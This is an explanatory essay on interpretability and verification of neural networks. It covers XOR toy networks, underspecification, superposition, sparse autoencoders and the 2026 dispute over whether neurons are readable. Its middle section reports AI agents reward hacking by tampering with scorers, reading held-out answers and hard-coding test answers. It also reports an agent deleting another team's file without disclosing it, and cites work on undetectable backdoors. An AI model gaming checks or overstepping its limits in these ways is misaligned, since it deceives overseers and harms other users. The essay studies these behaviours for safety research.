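# Can programs found by gradient descent be made verifiable and human-readable?

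## What gradient descent produces, and what "verifiable" and "readable" mean

Gradient descent is the training procedure behind nearly all current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots. It starts from a neural network, which is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers a little at a time to improve the formula's outputs on example data. After enough steps the formula can translate text or write software. It is then a working program, because a computer can run it to turn inputs into outputs. But no programmer wrote it, and it comes with no comments and no specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must or must never do over a stated set of inputs. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process, but the network learns its capabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,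 has written that this makes such systems opaque in a way that "fundamentally differs from traditional software".

For this reason, people want to prove that the program behaves as it should and to be able to read it. They often confuse these two goals.

### A network small enough to read

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers and biases are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and together with the fixed layout of the neurons they determine everything the network computes.

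XOR ("exclusive or") makes a convenient example. It takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A plain weighted sum cannot do this. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, shows that the best such formula, judged by squared error, outputs 0.5 for every input. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

y = max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

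| a | b | first neuron: max(0, a + b) | second neuron: max(0, a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

This network has nine weights, counting an output bias of zero. David Chiang's lecture notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) explain it in one line: XOR is OR minus AND. On bits, the second neuron is AND, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the first neuron minus the second is OR. OR minus AND therefore subtracts the second neuron twice, which gives the −2.

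A person picked those nine numbers. To find them, gradient descent needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Here the loss is the average squared error over the four rows of the table. Suppose that eight of the weights already have the values above and only the second neuron's outgoing weight, v, is wrong, at −1 instead of −2. Three rows come out right whatever v is, because the second neuron outputs zero there. The fourth row gives 2 + v = 1 where it should give 0, so the loss is (2 + v)²/4 = 0.25. The gradient is the slope of the loss as v changes, here (2 + v)/2 = 0.5. A positive slope means that raising v increases the loss, so gradient descent lowers v by some fraction of the slope. With a fraction of one half, v moves to −1.25 and the loss falls to about 0.14. Each further step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so v is about −1.997 after twenty steps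 and never exactly reaches −2.

Real training starts from random weights and adjusts them all at once, and nothing in the process favors round numbers. According to the textbook chapter, gradient descent would usually not find a clean, integer-valued solution like this one, even for XOR.

### From nine weights to trillions

Current language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (usually pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process each position separately. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is low when it gives the actual next token a high probability.

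Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a guide from February 2026, fits the whole procedure, including training, into 200 lines of plain Python. The program trains a transformer with 4,192 weights on a list of 32,000 first names. Over 1,000 steps the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which means that the typical probability of the correct next letter rises from 1 in 27 to roughly 1 in 11, and the model begins to produce plausible new names such as "kamon" and "karia". Anyone who knows Python can follow the code, but it only describes how to train and run a model. Whatever the model has learned about names is in the 4,192 weights, which have no comments to explain them.

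The largest models use the same kind of recipe with far more numbers. In July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released all 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download (Xinhua's *China Focus*, 2026). Reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

### The same function in different numbers

Size is only part of the trouble. Go back to the XOR network, multiply the second neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3, and divide its outgoing weight by 3:

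y = max(0, a + b) − (2/3) · max(0, 3a + 3b − 3)

When both bits are 1, the second neuron now outputs 3 instead of 1, and the network's output, 2 − (2/3) · 3, is still 0. In the other three cases the neuron outputs zero, as before. Changing four of the nine weights has left the function the same, even for fractional inputs, because max(0, 3z) always equals 3 · max(0, z). *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the general rule that, in a ReLU network, any positive factor works at any neuron between input and output.

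The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that reordering a layer's neurons, along with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the sum they feed into. The XOR network has two possible orderings, and the 64-neuron layer in Karpathy's small model has about 10⁸⁹.

So a trained network is one arbitrary member of an enormous family of networks that behave identically. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), a paper from a group centred at MIT, uses this to explain why trained weights look random even when the task is simple and the network is as small as possible. Training starts from random numbers, and that randomness carries through to which member of the family comes out. A single weight of −2/3 therefore means nothing by itself. Rescaling does preserve the product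 of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which is −2 in both versions.

We can fix this part of the problem by agreeing on a standard form, for example by scaling every neuron until its largest incoming weight has size 1. The MIT group's method begins with a clean-up of this general kind. Rescaling the weights does not remove other obstacles, such as concepts whose representations overlap on the same neurons.

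Compare a written version of the same function, for a lamp on a staircase with a switch at each end:

```python
lamp_on = upstairs_switch != downstairs_switch  # flipping either switch changes the lamp
```

The names connect the bits to things in a house, and the comment gives a purpose that anyone can check the code against. A reader who wants the lamp to light only when both switches are up will replace `!=` with `and`. The network can also be edited, since changing −2 to −1 turns XOR into OR. But a person has to know the OR-minus-AND analysis to see that, and in the rescaled version the same edit is from −2/3 to −1/3.

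On the podcast AXRP (2023), the researcher Neel Nanda compared studying networks to recovering source code from a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions. Compiling also removes names and comments, but engineers can still reconstruct a good deal of the source. The comparison is probably too optimistic in one respect, because a network never had source code that a person understood, and a short version may not exist.

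### Two different properties

Here, a program is verifiable when somebody can prove a stated property of it for every input in a stated set. If f is the program, S the set of inputs and P the property, the claim is that P(x, f(x)) holds for all x in S. Formal verification means proving such a claim mathematically and having a machine check the proof, often with a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, which checks every step. For the XOR network on bits, S has four members, and the table above covers them all. Two 32-bit inputs would have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which a computer would need 585 years to try at a billion per second, so beyond toy cases a proof has to rely on reasoning about the program instead of a list of its outputs.

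A program is human-readable when a person can predict its behaviour from the text, even on untested inputs, and can edit the text to change that behaviour as intended. Unlike a proof, readability comes in degrees and depends on the reader.

A program can be verifiable without being readable. Suppose training on the four XOR cases produces a network with 500 neurons when two would be enough. It has 2,001 weights and no obvious structure. Running it on all four inputs still establishes whether it computes XOR on bits, but doesn't show how it does so.

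The opposite case needs only two lines:

```python
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

Whether a program can be verified depends on the property to be proved, so calling a program "verified" without naming the property tells the reader very little. For example, a short program repeats one rule until n reaches 1: if n is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 5, the sequence runs 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A schoolchild can follow the rule and alter it. Whether the loop stops for every positive whole number is the Collatz conjecture, which ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, lists as still open. The site also carries a weaker result by Lech Mazur from September 2026, checked in Lean: below any large enough bound, at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 · ln(n) steps. This result does not settle whether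 the loop stops for any particular n that a user might type in. It is easy to prove, however, that if n starts as a positive whole number, it stays one.

In everyday software, a readable program usually lacks a proof because the property to be proved is false. For example, `average = total / count` is very easy to read, but it crashes when the count is zero.

Readability and verifiability each leave a gap without the other. People reading long code overlook cases that a proof would cover. But a proof establishes only the property in the specification, and a person has to judge whether that property is the right one. Somebody therefore has to be able to read the specification, even when nobody can read the program.

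### What a method has to deliver

In an early forum post on "mechanistic transparency", Daniel Filan, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out the aim of reading networks (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). Filan wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, which developers could read without running the system. The pseudocode might use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", provided that each step breaks down into smaller ones, until the pieces are small enough for someone to understand with pen and paper within an hour. The field that now pursues this goal is called mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers analyse a trained network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes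 the goal as reverse engineering networks into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts".

Filan's aim and the wish for proofs give five requirements for any method meant to replace opaque weights with a verifiable and readable program.

1. Faithfulness on all relevant inputs. The explanation or extracted program has to match what the network does. The lamp code and the XOR network agree on all four pairs of bits, but if both inputs are 0.5 the network outputs 1 while the code reports that the switches are equal. For a digital switch this is harmless. For a noisy voltage it is a bug. Filan proposed a way around small mismatches, which is to deploy the reconstructed program instead of the original network, so that the thing people have read is also the thing that runs.

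2. A specification worth proving. "The output is always 0 or 1" is true of the XOR network on bits, and equally true of a program that always returns 0. For XOR the full specification is a table with four rows. Nobody has anything comparable for "answers medical questions well".

3. A size that people or tools can handle. This covers the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. A thousand small modules, each of them clear, can still defeat a reader if every one depends on all the others.

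4. Names that mean something. A 256-layer image classifier is, quite accurately, its first 128 layers followed by its last 128, and a two-line program to that effect would be short, faithful and useless. Names can also mislead. Calling the second XOR neuron `both` is right for two bits. Give the neuron a third input with the same weight and it outputs 1 when any two of the three are on and 2 when all three are, so the name no longer fits.

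5. Performance close to the network's. If the readable version is much worse at the task, developers will go on using the unreadable one. Filan's later post *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* asks for transparency at little or no cost in performance. It adds that the method itself should rest on a trusted algorithm and not, as a rule, on another machine-learning system, since otherwise someone would have to check that system first.

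The requirements conflict. A complete printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful and loses no performance, but it is too long and its numbers have no meaningful names. The description "it predicts the next word" is short and uses familiar words, but it gives a reader almost no help to work out which word comes next.

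## Why optimising a metric gives no safety guarantee

Gradient descent lowers the average error on a set of training examples. A low training error by itself shows little, because a large network can memorise the examples. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) points out that many network designs can even fit pure noise, which contains nothing to learn.

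Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the network on those. Suppose they hold back 10,000 examples, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, and the network gets 97% of them right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, then puts its accuracy on future examples from that source between about 95.6% and 98.4%, with 95% confidence. The margin is 1.36/√n for n test examples, regardless of the network's size or internal structure, so nobody has to read the weights to calculate it.

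This is a real guarantee, but it covers only the average of the quantity the developers measured, on inputs from the same source. Most safety requirements are different. A rule such as "never delete a customer's files" has to hold on unusual inputs too, the loss may not measure it at all, and a single failure breaks it.

### Different programs with the same score

The XOR network from the previous section computes max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1). Here is another one:

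y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

This network returns the distance between a and b, so it also gives 0, 1, 1, 0 on bits. Both networks have two neurons, nine weights and zero loss on the four training cases. But if both inputs are 0.5, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so they are different functions, unlike the rescaled copies in the previous section. Further training on the same four cases would not favour either of them, because neither has any error left to reduce.

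*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and nothing in the procedure determines which one it returns. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 1.2 with D = 1 day. The standard formula for the epidemic's peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, gives 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In the paper's own simulation, two fits to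 identical early data had peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which forecast gradient descent produced.

The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. On ordinary test photographs, all 50 were about 75.9% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not predict its score on the pixelated ones.

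The effect was much smaller when the researchers changed the brightness instead, with the copies differing by only 0.3 points. Larger models and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Copies of a bigger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, against 0.1 on ordinary ones. The team also trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Two of them gave almost identical risk estimates on images from the four camera types used in training, but quite different estimates on images from a fifth.

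D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for every behaviour that an application needs. This is good advice, but the tests only cover conditions that somebody has thought of.

### Scoring well by cheating

Case counts from later in the epidemic would have settled the forecast. More data does not help when the metric rewards the wrong thing.

Developers train many current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. This can produce what researchers call reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the checks cover the numbers from 1 to 12. This passes all of them:

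```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in {2, 3, 5, 7, 11}
```

It gives a wrong answer for 13 and every larger prime. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as a file editor, has further options. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a test for agents that train other models. The test checks for two of these options: changing the code that computes the score, and reading the held-out answers during training.

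Training encourages such behaviour when cheating passes the checks more often than honest work does. Suppose that honest attempts pass 30% of the time and cheating attempts pass 90% of the time. If the model cheats in a fraction q of its attempts, its average reward is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.3 + 0.6q. This rises with q, so training pushes q up as long as the model cheats at least occasionally. Now add a detector that catches a fraction d of the cheats and gives them a score of zero. The average reward for cheating falls to 0.9(1 − d), which is still higher than the reward for honest work if d is below two thirds. Even when d is above two thirds, any cheat that the detector misses keeps its full reward, so training can favour the kinds that are hard to spot. Efroni notes that detection usually relies on human inspection or on language models acting as judges, and that both can be unreliable.

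In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

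The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is large (the range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers. The best results suggest that cheating on tasks like these is not inevitable, but they do not carry over to every setting, because cheating rates depend heavily on the task and the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark.

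The wording of the instructions matters too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, in which agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no example to copy, 33% of them cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

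Counts of this kind can also miss cases. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search its evaluation records for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Now suppose that the checks measure exactly what the developer wants and the model passes every one. It could still fail in use, and the possible failure rate is easy to calculate. If each use fails independently with probability p, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open is the p for which this probability is 0.05:

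(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but these tests cannot establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. The risk accumulates over long tasks. If each step of an agent's work fails 0.03% of the time, a job of 1,000 steps goes wrong about 26% of the time.

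All this assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. Suppose a model always fails on a kind of input that makes up one in a million test cases. Ten thousand random tests will miss it 99% of the time, and it adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the average error rate. But a user whose work consists of such inputs will see only failures, and an attacker who finds one can send it as often as they like. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no efficient test can find.

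Accidental failures can go unnoticed even on ordinary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers measured how often a model would get all 16 answers for a family right, four for each variant, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

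This measure is strict. A model that answers a prompt correctly in five of its six runs scores 83% on a single try, but four of those runs picked at random are all correct only a third of the time. Random failures on individual runs explain only part of the drop, though. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, for a whole family. It scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts. It gets these wrong nearly every time, so anyone who finds one can reliably reproduce the failure.

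Failures are hard to find because success on one prompt is weak evidence of success on similar prompts. In one test, four variants of a spatial question followed the same logic, but 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three variants produced 11 failures in total.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the percentages don't measure failure rates on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers solved 90.8% of the original prompts, fewer than the best models did. The table lists these results beside the cheating rates that Gray Swan and Faisal report.

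| Model | Runs with cheating | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 92.5% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 87.1% | 56.8% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Opus 5.5 are about equally accurate on a single try, but Hydrogen cheated more than four times as often. A buyer who looked only at the accuracy column would miss this difference.

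### Why trained networks usually work anyway

Trained networks usually do well on inputs they have never seen, even though the argument so far makes it sound surprising that they work at all. Any account of the risks has to be consistent with this.

One explanation is that training tends to find simple functions. The fake prime checker above is a lookup table, so it needs more entries to pass checks on more numbers, while a program that tests for divisors stays the same length. With enough examples, the shortest program that fits them all is unlikely to be a table.

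Chatterjee and Sudijono turned this idea into a theorem. They defined a small programming language and showed that a short program in it corresponds to a ReLU network with a short description, once the repetitions in its weights are compressed. They then considered the network with the shortest description that fits all the training data. Their proof rests on counting, and a simplified version needs only the formula from the previous subsection. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) networks with descriptions of at most K bits. Any one of them that errs on more than a fraction p of new inputs will fit n random examples with probability below (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that even one such bad network fits the data is therefore below 2^(K+1) · (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

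p ≈ (3 + 0.69 · (K + 1)) / n

The first term is the old bound of 3/n, and the second accounts for choosing among many candidates. With a million examples and a description of 1,000 bits, the error rate is at most about 0.07%. If the shortest description takes a trillion bits, the bound is far above 100%, so it doesn't limit the error rate at all.

For recognising primes up to N, the theorem guarantees an error rate of order 1/√N from roughly √N · ln N random examples. Ignoring constant factors, about 14,000 examples would be enough for an error rate of 0.1% on the numbers up to a million. This is a strong result, since always answering "not prime" would be wrong about 8% of the time. But it still allows a thousand wrong answers, and the theorem does not identify them.

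The theorem also has conditions that real training rarely meets. The data must be free of errors, and the test numbers must come from the same range as the training numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover longer inputs, on which trained models often fail. Most importantly, it applies only to the shortest network that fits the data, and the proof does not show that gradient descent finds that network. As evidence on this point, Chatterjee and Sudijono list several experiments in which networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and others with similar results after training by gradient descent.

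Even a strong preference for simplicity would not settle every choice between programs. The two XOR networks are the same size, so simplicity gives no reason to choose between them. The 50 image classifiers came from the same training procedure, so they were subject to whatever preference for simplicity it has, yet they handled pixelated photographs differently.

The simpler rule is sometimes the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous. "Ink means cancer" is a much simpler rule than anything about a lesion's shape and colour, and it does well on held-out photographs from the same clinics. It fails on patients no doctor has examined yet. Developers who know about the ink can test for it, but to find a shortcut nobody has thought of, they would have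 to look at what the network computes, which means looking at its weights.

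## Why the weights of a trained network are hard to read

Several obstacles make a network's weights hard to read, and a remedy for one often leaves the others in place. Size is the most obvious obstacle, though probably not the worst. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has 27 billion weights but, going by figures in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), only about 1.3 million neurons. A person reading one short description of a neuron per minute, 40 hours a week, would finish in about 11 years. A team could manage that, and software could do it much faster, but only if each neuron has a short description.

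The weights have no labels showing what each neuron responds to, so researchers try to find out by experiment. They run the network on a large body of text, collect the passages on which a neuron's output (its activation) is strongest, and look for what those passages have in common. This also avoids the problem that many weight settings give the same function, because rescaling or reordering the neurons changes the weights but not which passages activate a neuron most strongly.

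The method works poorly when the passages seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and no short name seems to describe such a neuron accurately. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Many neurons can also contribute to the same behaviour. Suppose that a model has to name the capital of France, and that 20 neurons each add 0.5 to the score for "Paris", giving it 10 against 6 for "London". If a researcher switches off any one of the 20, Paris still wins by 9.5 to 6. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time could therefore conclude that none of them matters, even though switching off nine together would change the answer.

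### Three concepts in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

A small example shows how this could work and what it costs. Suppose that a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a violin. It can give each of them a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

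cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), violin = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a picture's contents by adding the directions of the things in it. It reads a concept back by multiplying the two stored numbers by the matching entries of that concept's direction, adding the results and applying ReLU. A picture of only a cat gives a cat reading of 1, and car and violin readings of −0.5 each, which ReLU turns into zero.

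| In the picture | Stored numbers | Cat, car and violin readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when the picture contains only one object. When a cat and a car appear together, they interfere, and each reads at half strength. If all three objects appear, they cancel out, and the picture reads as empty.

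Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, superposition would go wrong in only about 0.03% of pictures, those where two or more appear together. A network that gave cats and cars a number each and ignored violins would go wrong in 1% of pictures, more than 30 times as often. If each concept appeared in half of all pictures, both schemes would go wrong half the time, so superposition would have no advantage. Superposition therefore makes most sense for rare concepts, and a language model has to handle many of them.

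Real networks also have many more dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03 (1/√1,000), compared with 0.5 here, so a huge number of directions can coexist with little interference between any two. But the small overlaps add up, and with 100 other concepts present at full strength, their combined effect on a reading is typically about 0.3.

Superposition looks like polysemanticity to someone who studies single neurons. If two neurons held the two stored numbers, the second would go up for cars and down for violins. But the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. For example, two concepts could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would react to both concepts, but the directions are perpendicular, so the readings wouldn't interfere.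 A researcher could separate these concepts by rotating the axes. With three concepts in two dimensions, no rotation is enough because there are more concepts than axes.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, researchers have to recover the concept directions from the activations. Their main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. One half turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f, the features, and the other half tries to rebuild x from that list:

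f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

Training determines W, b, D and c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The penalty in the last term of the loss pushes most features to zero, and the researcher picks its strength, λ.

Without the penalty, the features would be ambiguous. The directions for cat, car and violin add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the rebuilt numbers. The lists (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both reproduce a lone cat exactly. Their sums are 1 and 2.5, so the penalty is smaller for the first list, which is the correct one. Even in this example, an autoencoder that uses the three true directions in both halves gives cat and car only half their true strength when they appear together.

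On real models the losses were large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the autoencoder's rebuilt version usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a behaviour through several layers would require an autoencoder at each one, and the damage could add up. Neel Nanda replied that the point seemed true, although the conversion into computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. Still, the model was using whatever the rebuilt version lacks, so an explanation in terms of the features alone is not faithful.

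A second problem concerns the scores researchers use to judge autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The usual quality measures and automated scores of how interpretable the features were came out broadly similar to those for trained transformers. A random network has learned nothing, but the text it processes has plenty of structure. For instance, the network still turns every word into a pattern of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday". That feature is easy to describe, but it tells a researcher nothing about what training did. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the features are part of the model's own mechanism, unless the same score is clearly lower for a random network.

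### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need the second network. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition, partly with evidence from InceptionV1. The essay says that evidence was misread.

Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron spreads during training from one thing to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron is similar, and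 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts that still made sense. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several. With the original size and training data, ordinary design changes made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none when researchers first studied the network. These results are good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main cause of the mixing in InceptionV1, though language models have to handle far more concepts than an image classifier does.

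Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly positive or negative, and the audits treat these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since, so the difference doesn't show how much easier to interpret the models have become.

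Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages. One neuron fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, and whether it has one function or several depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. Some neurons appeared to have a second function because of a fault in the tool, which looked only at the preceding text and so missed that the Titanic neuron often fires when "boat" is the next word. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five tests researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. The same neuron can pass one test and fail another.

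A follow-up from Goodfire depends less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. For each token, the team kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, though Bushnaq's point applies here too, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

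Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, and could estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted these estimates, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

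This is a much stricter standard than requiring a plausible label, but 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so about 98% of its flags are false.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers pass along. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both contexts it makes the word "John"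 more likely, so its effect is easy to describe even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Superposition could still occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there and not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression more and partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, concepts overlap while the network passes them along, and the network mostly separates them when it computes with them. That would fit the findings from Goodfire and from Shone and Dunlap, although Linsefors presents it as a belief based partly on toy models.

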